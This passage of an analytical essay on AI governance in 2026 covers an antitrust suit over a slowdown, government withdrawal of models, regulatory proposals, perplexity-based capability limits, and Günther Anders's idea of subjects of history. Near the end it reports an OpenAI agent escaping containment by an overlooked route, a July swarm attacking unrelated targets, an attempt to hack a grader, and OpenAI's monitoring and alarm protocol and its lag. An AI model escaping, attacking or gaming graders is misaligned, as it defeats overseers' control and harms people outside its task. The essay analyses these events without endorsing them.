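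Competition is also partly a legal duty. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The lawsuit is only an accusation, but it shows that technology is not the only thing keeping the companies from stopping together. Legislators wrote the antitrust laws to keep prices down, and they could make an exception for safety, as they already have for farmers' cooperatives and some other groups.

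### A government that can switch models off

Amodei has complained that politics is too slow for AI, comparing it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But the American government acted much faster on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

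This is the clearest case of steering in the record. Officials took a leading company's best products off the market, against its commercial interest, and nothing in the technology prevented them. The case fits poorly with Anders's image of politicians running after the assembly line, and with the view that capital always prevails. But the order affected one company's models for less than three weeks and did not slow the development of new ones elsewhere. A government can evidently stop a model without having decided where the technology should go.

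When President Trump did state a direction, he favoured moving ahead. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it obliged nobody to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei views it more favourably and says it advocates steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic has begun to carry out.

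### Proposals

The more ambitious limits have not become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for a law | Require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies; let the government block risky training; impose a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily |
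| Altman and Greg Brockman's limits | Have companies agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | No agreement |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Create a federal regulator and evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators in companies, make developers liable, allow limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

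Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research in February 2026 to leading about a quarter of it in August.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones, but Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from claims for damages. A company that only wanted to keep out newcomers would have little reason to ask for either.

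Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, go further in one respect. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they mean it, they reject the technological imperative outright. But their limits depend on a way to measure how capable a model is, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

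Pachocki published some of OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting this disadvantage. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would change how companies build powerful models without making the models less powerful. But within a week of the proposal, two fierce rivals had shown each other figures that companies usually keep secret, and an agreement would need this kind of disclosure.

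China has made statements but no commitments. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Amodei argues against stopping partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but a party that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons not to hurry. Nobody outside China can yet check whether the party acts on those reasons. The only practical step the two governments have taken together so far is a hotline for reporting incidents.

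### How, but hardly whether

Amodei sometimes sounds like one of Anders's chancellors when he writes about AI's arrival. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable" and wrote that humanity was about to be handed almost unimaginable power. He does not say in that sentence who is handing it over, though his own company is one of the few that could be. In the same essay he dismisses the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling, but one could say the same of the belief that the transition is inevitable.

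By November he wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He sees these choices as mostly about how to build it and how fast. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be safe, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In 2023 he saw little point even in slowing down, because the models were so weak that studying them would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. He now thinks there is a great deal to learn from them, so extra time would be useful.

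The first part of Amodei's phrase is a forecast about what others will do, and the second is a judgement about what would be good. Anders tended to run the two together, but they are separable here. If every government agreed to stop, Amodei would still have to argue that stopping was undesirable. He does give reasons, such as the diseases he expects AI to cure, so he is not simply obeying a machine. But as long as he believes that others will carry on, he doesn't have to find out whether those reasons are good enough on their own.

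### Claude's quarter of the research

All this assumes that only people or their institutions can be subjects of history. Anders gave little support to the agent reading, on which technology itself acts, but AI might provide some.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimates rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which are closely related to Claude and may share its blind spots. A constant bias, however, can't easily explain so large a rise. Leading work also involves more than writing code for it. Infobae reported in October 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*) that the model produced over nine tenths of the company's code contributions, so much of what it wrote must have served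 projects that people led.

Claude led this quarter of the work under human supervision. At Anthropic, such supervision increasingly means that engineers direct the work and review the results instead of writing code line by line. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon. The 14-day rule also shows that the company can still decide what Claude works on.

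OpenAI says that detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and that automated investigators look more closely at anything suspicious. If these systems find a probable breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In the escape of 20 September, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers 3 minutes later, but the agent had already got out. People supervised the agent after the fact, and mostly through other AI systems. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models.

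### Agents, and subjects of history

The agent of 20 September had a goal, and when its first route failed, it found a second that its makers had overlooked, although its training already penalised such escapes. The swarm in July went further and attacked targets that had nothing to do with its task. A loom can injure a weaver, but it cannot look for another way to reach a goal. Describing these newer systems without mentioning aims takes longer and predicts their behaviour less well. In this modest sense they are agents, as no earlier machine was, whether or not they are aware of anything.

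The opposing case is that companies still set the aims. Somebody at OpenAI gave the September agent its task, and it broke the rules to find the kind of information it was supposed to find. Even the attempt to hack the grader was a way to get high marks, a goal that people had built into the training. The systems also run on computers that a company pays for and can switch off. The July incident qualifies this last point, since it showed that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). People can also instil an aim by accident that nobody at the company wanted, such as getting high marks by any means.

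Both sides could be right, because an agent need not be a subject of history. The workers who marched in 1914 had aims, found their own ways to survive in the trenches and sometimes disobeyed, but Anders still called them co-historical. An AI system that leads a research project within Anthropic's plans is in a similar position. It has far more initiative than a loom, but it still takes part in the history of Anthropic, its rivals and the governments that regulate them.

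Anders's own criterion is that one can explain the fortunes of a subject of history from within it. At present nobody can explain why one Claude model follows another without mentioning investors, chip makers, rival laboratories and the Commerce Department. If models designed their successors, chose their aims, and obtained the computers to train them, much more of the explanation would lie in the models themselves. Full self-improvement in this sense would be the first good case for the agent reading. But even then the subject would be particular AI systems, perhaps with conflicting aims, and not technology as such, since washing machines and nuclear reactors would still be passive.

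People could also give AI this position before it can take it. Anders used the word *mit-maschinell*, or "co-machinistic", for people who fit themselves to machines until they can no longer take responsibility for what they do, and Political Theology Network applies it to users of AI. It quotes his description of computing machines that "assume responsibility" while humans stand by gratefully and wash their hands. An engineer who approves Claude's work because there is too much to read, and because Claude has usually been right, has given up responsibility in the way Anders described. The company's records would list this as human supervision, just as they would if the engineer had studied the work and was still in charge of it.
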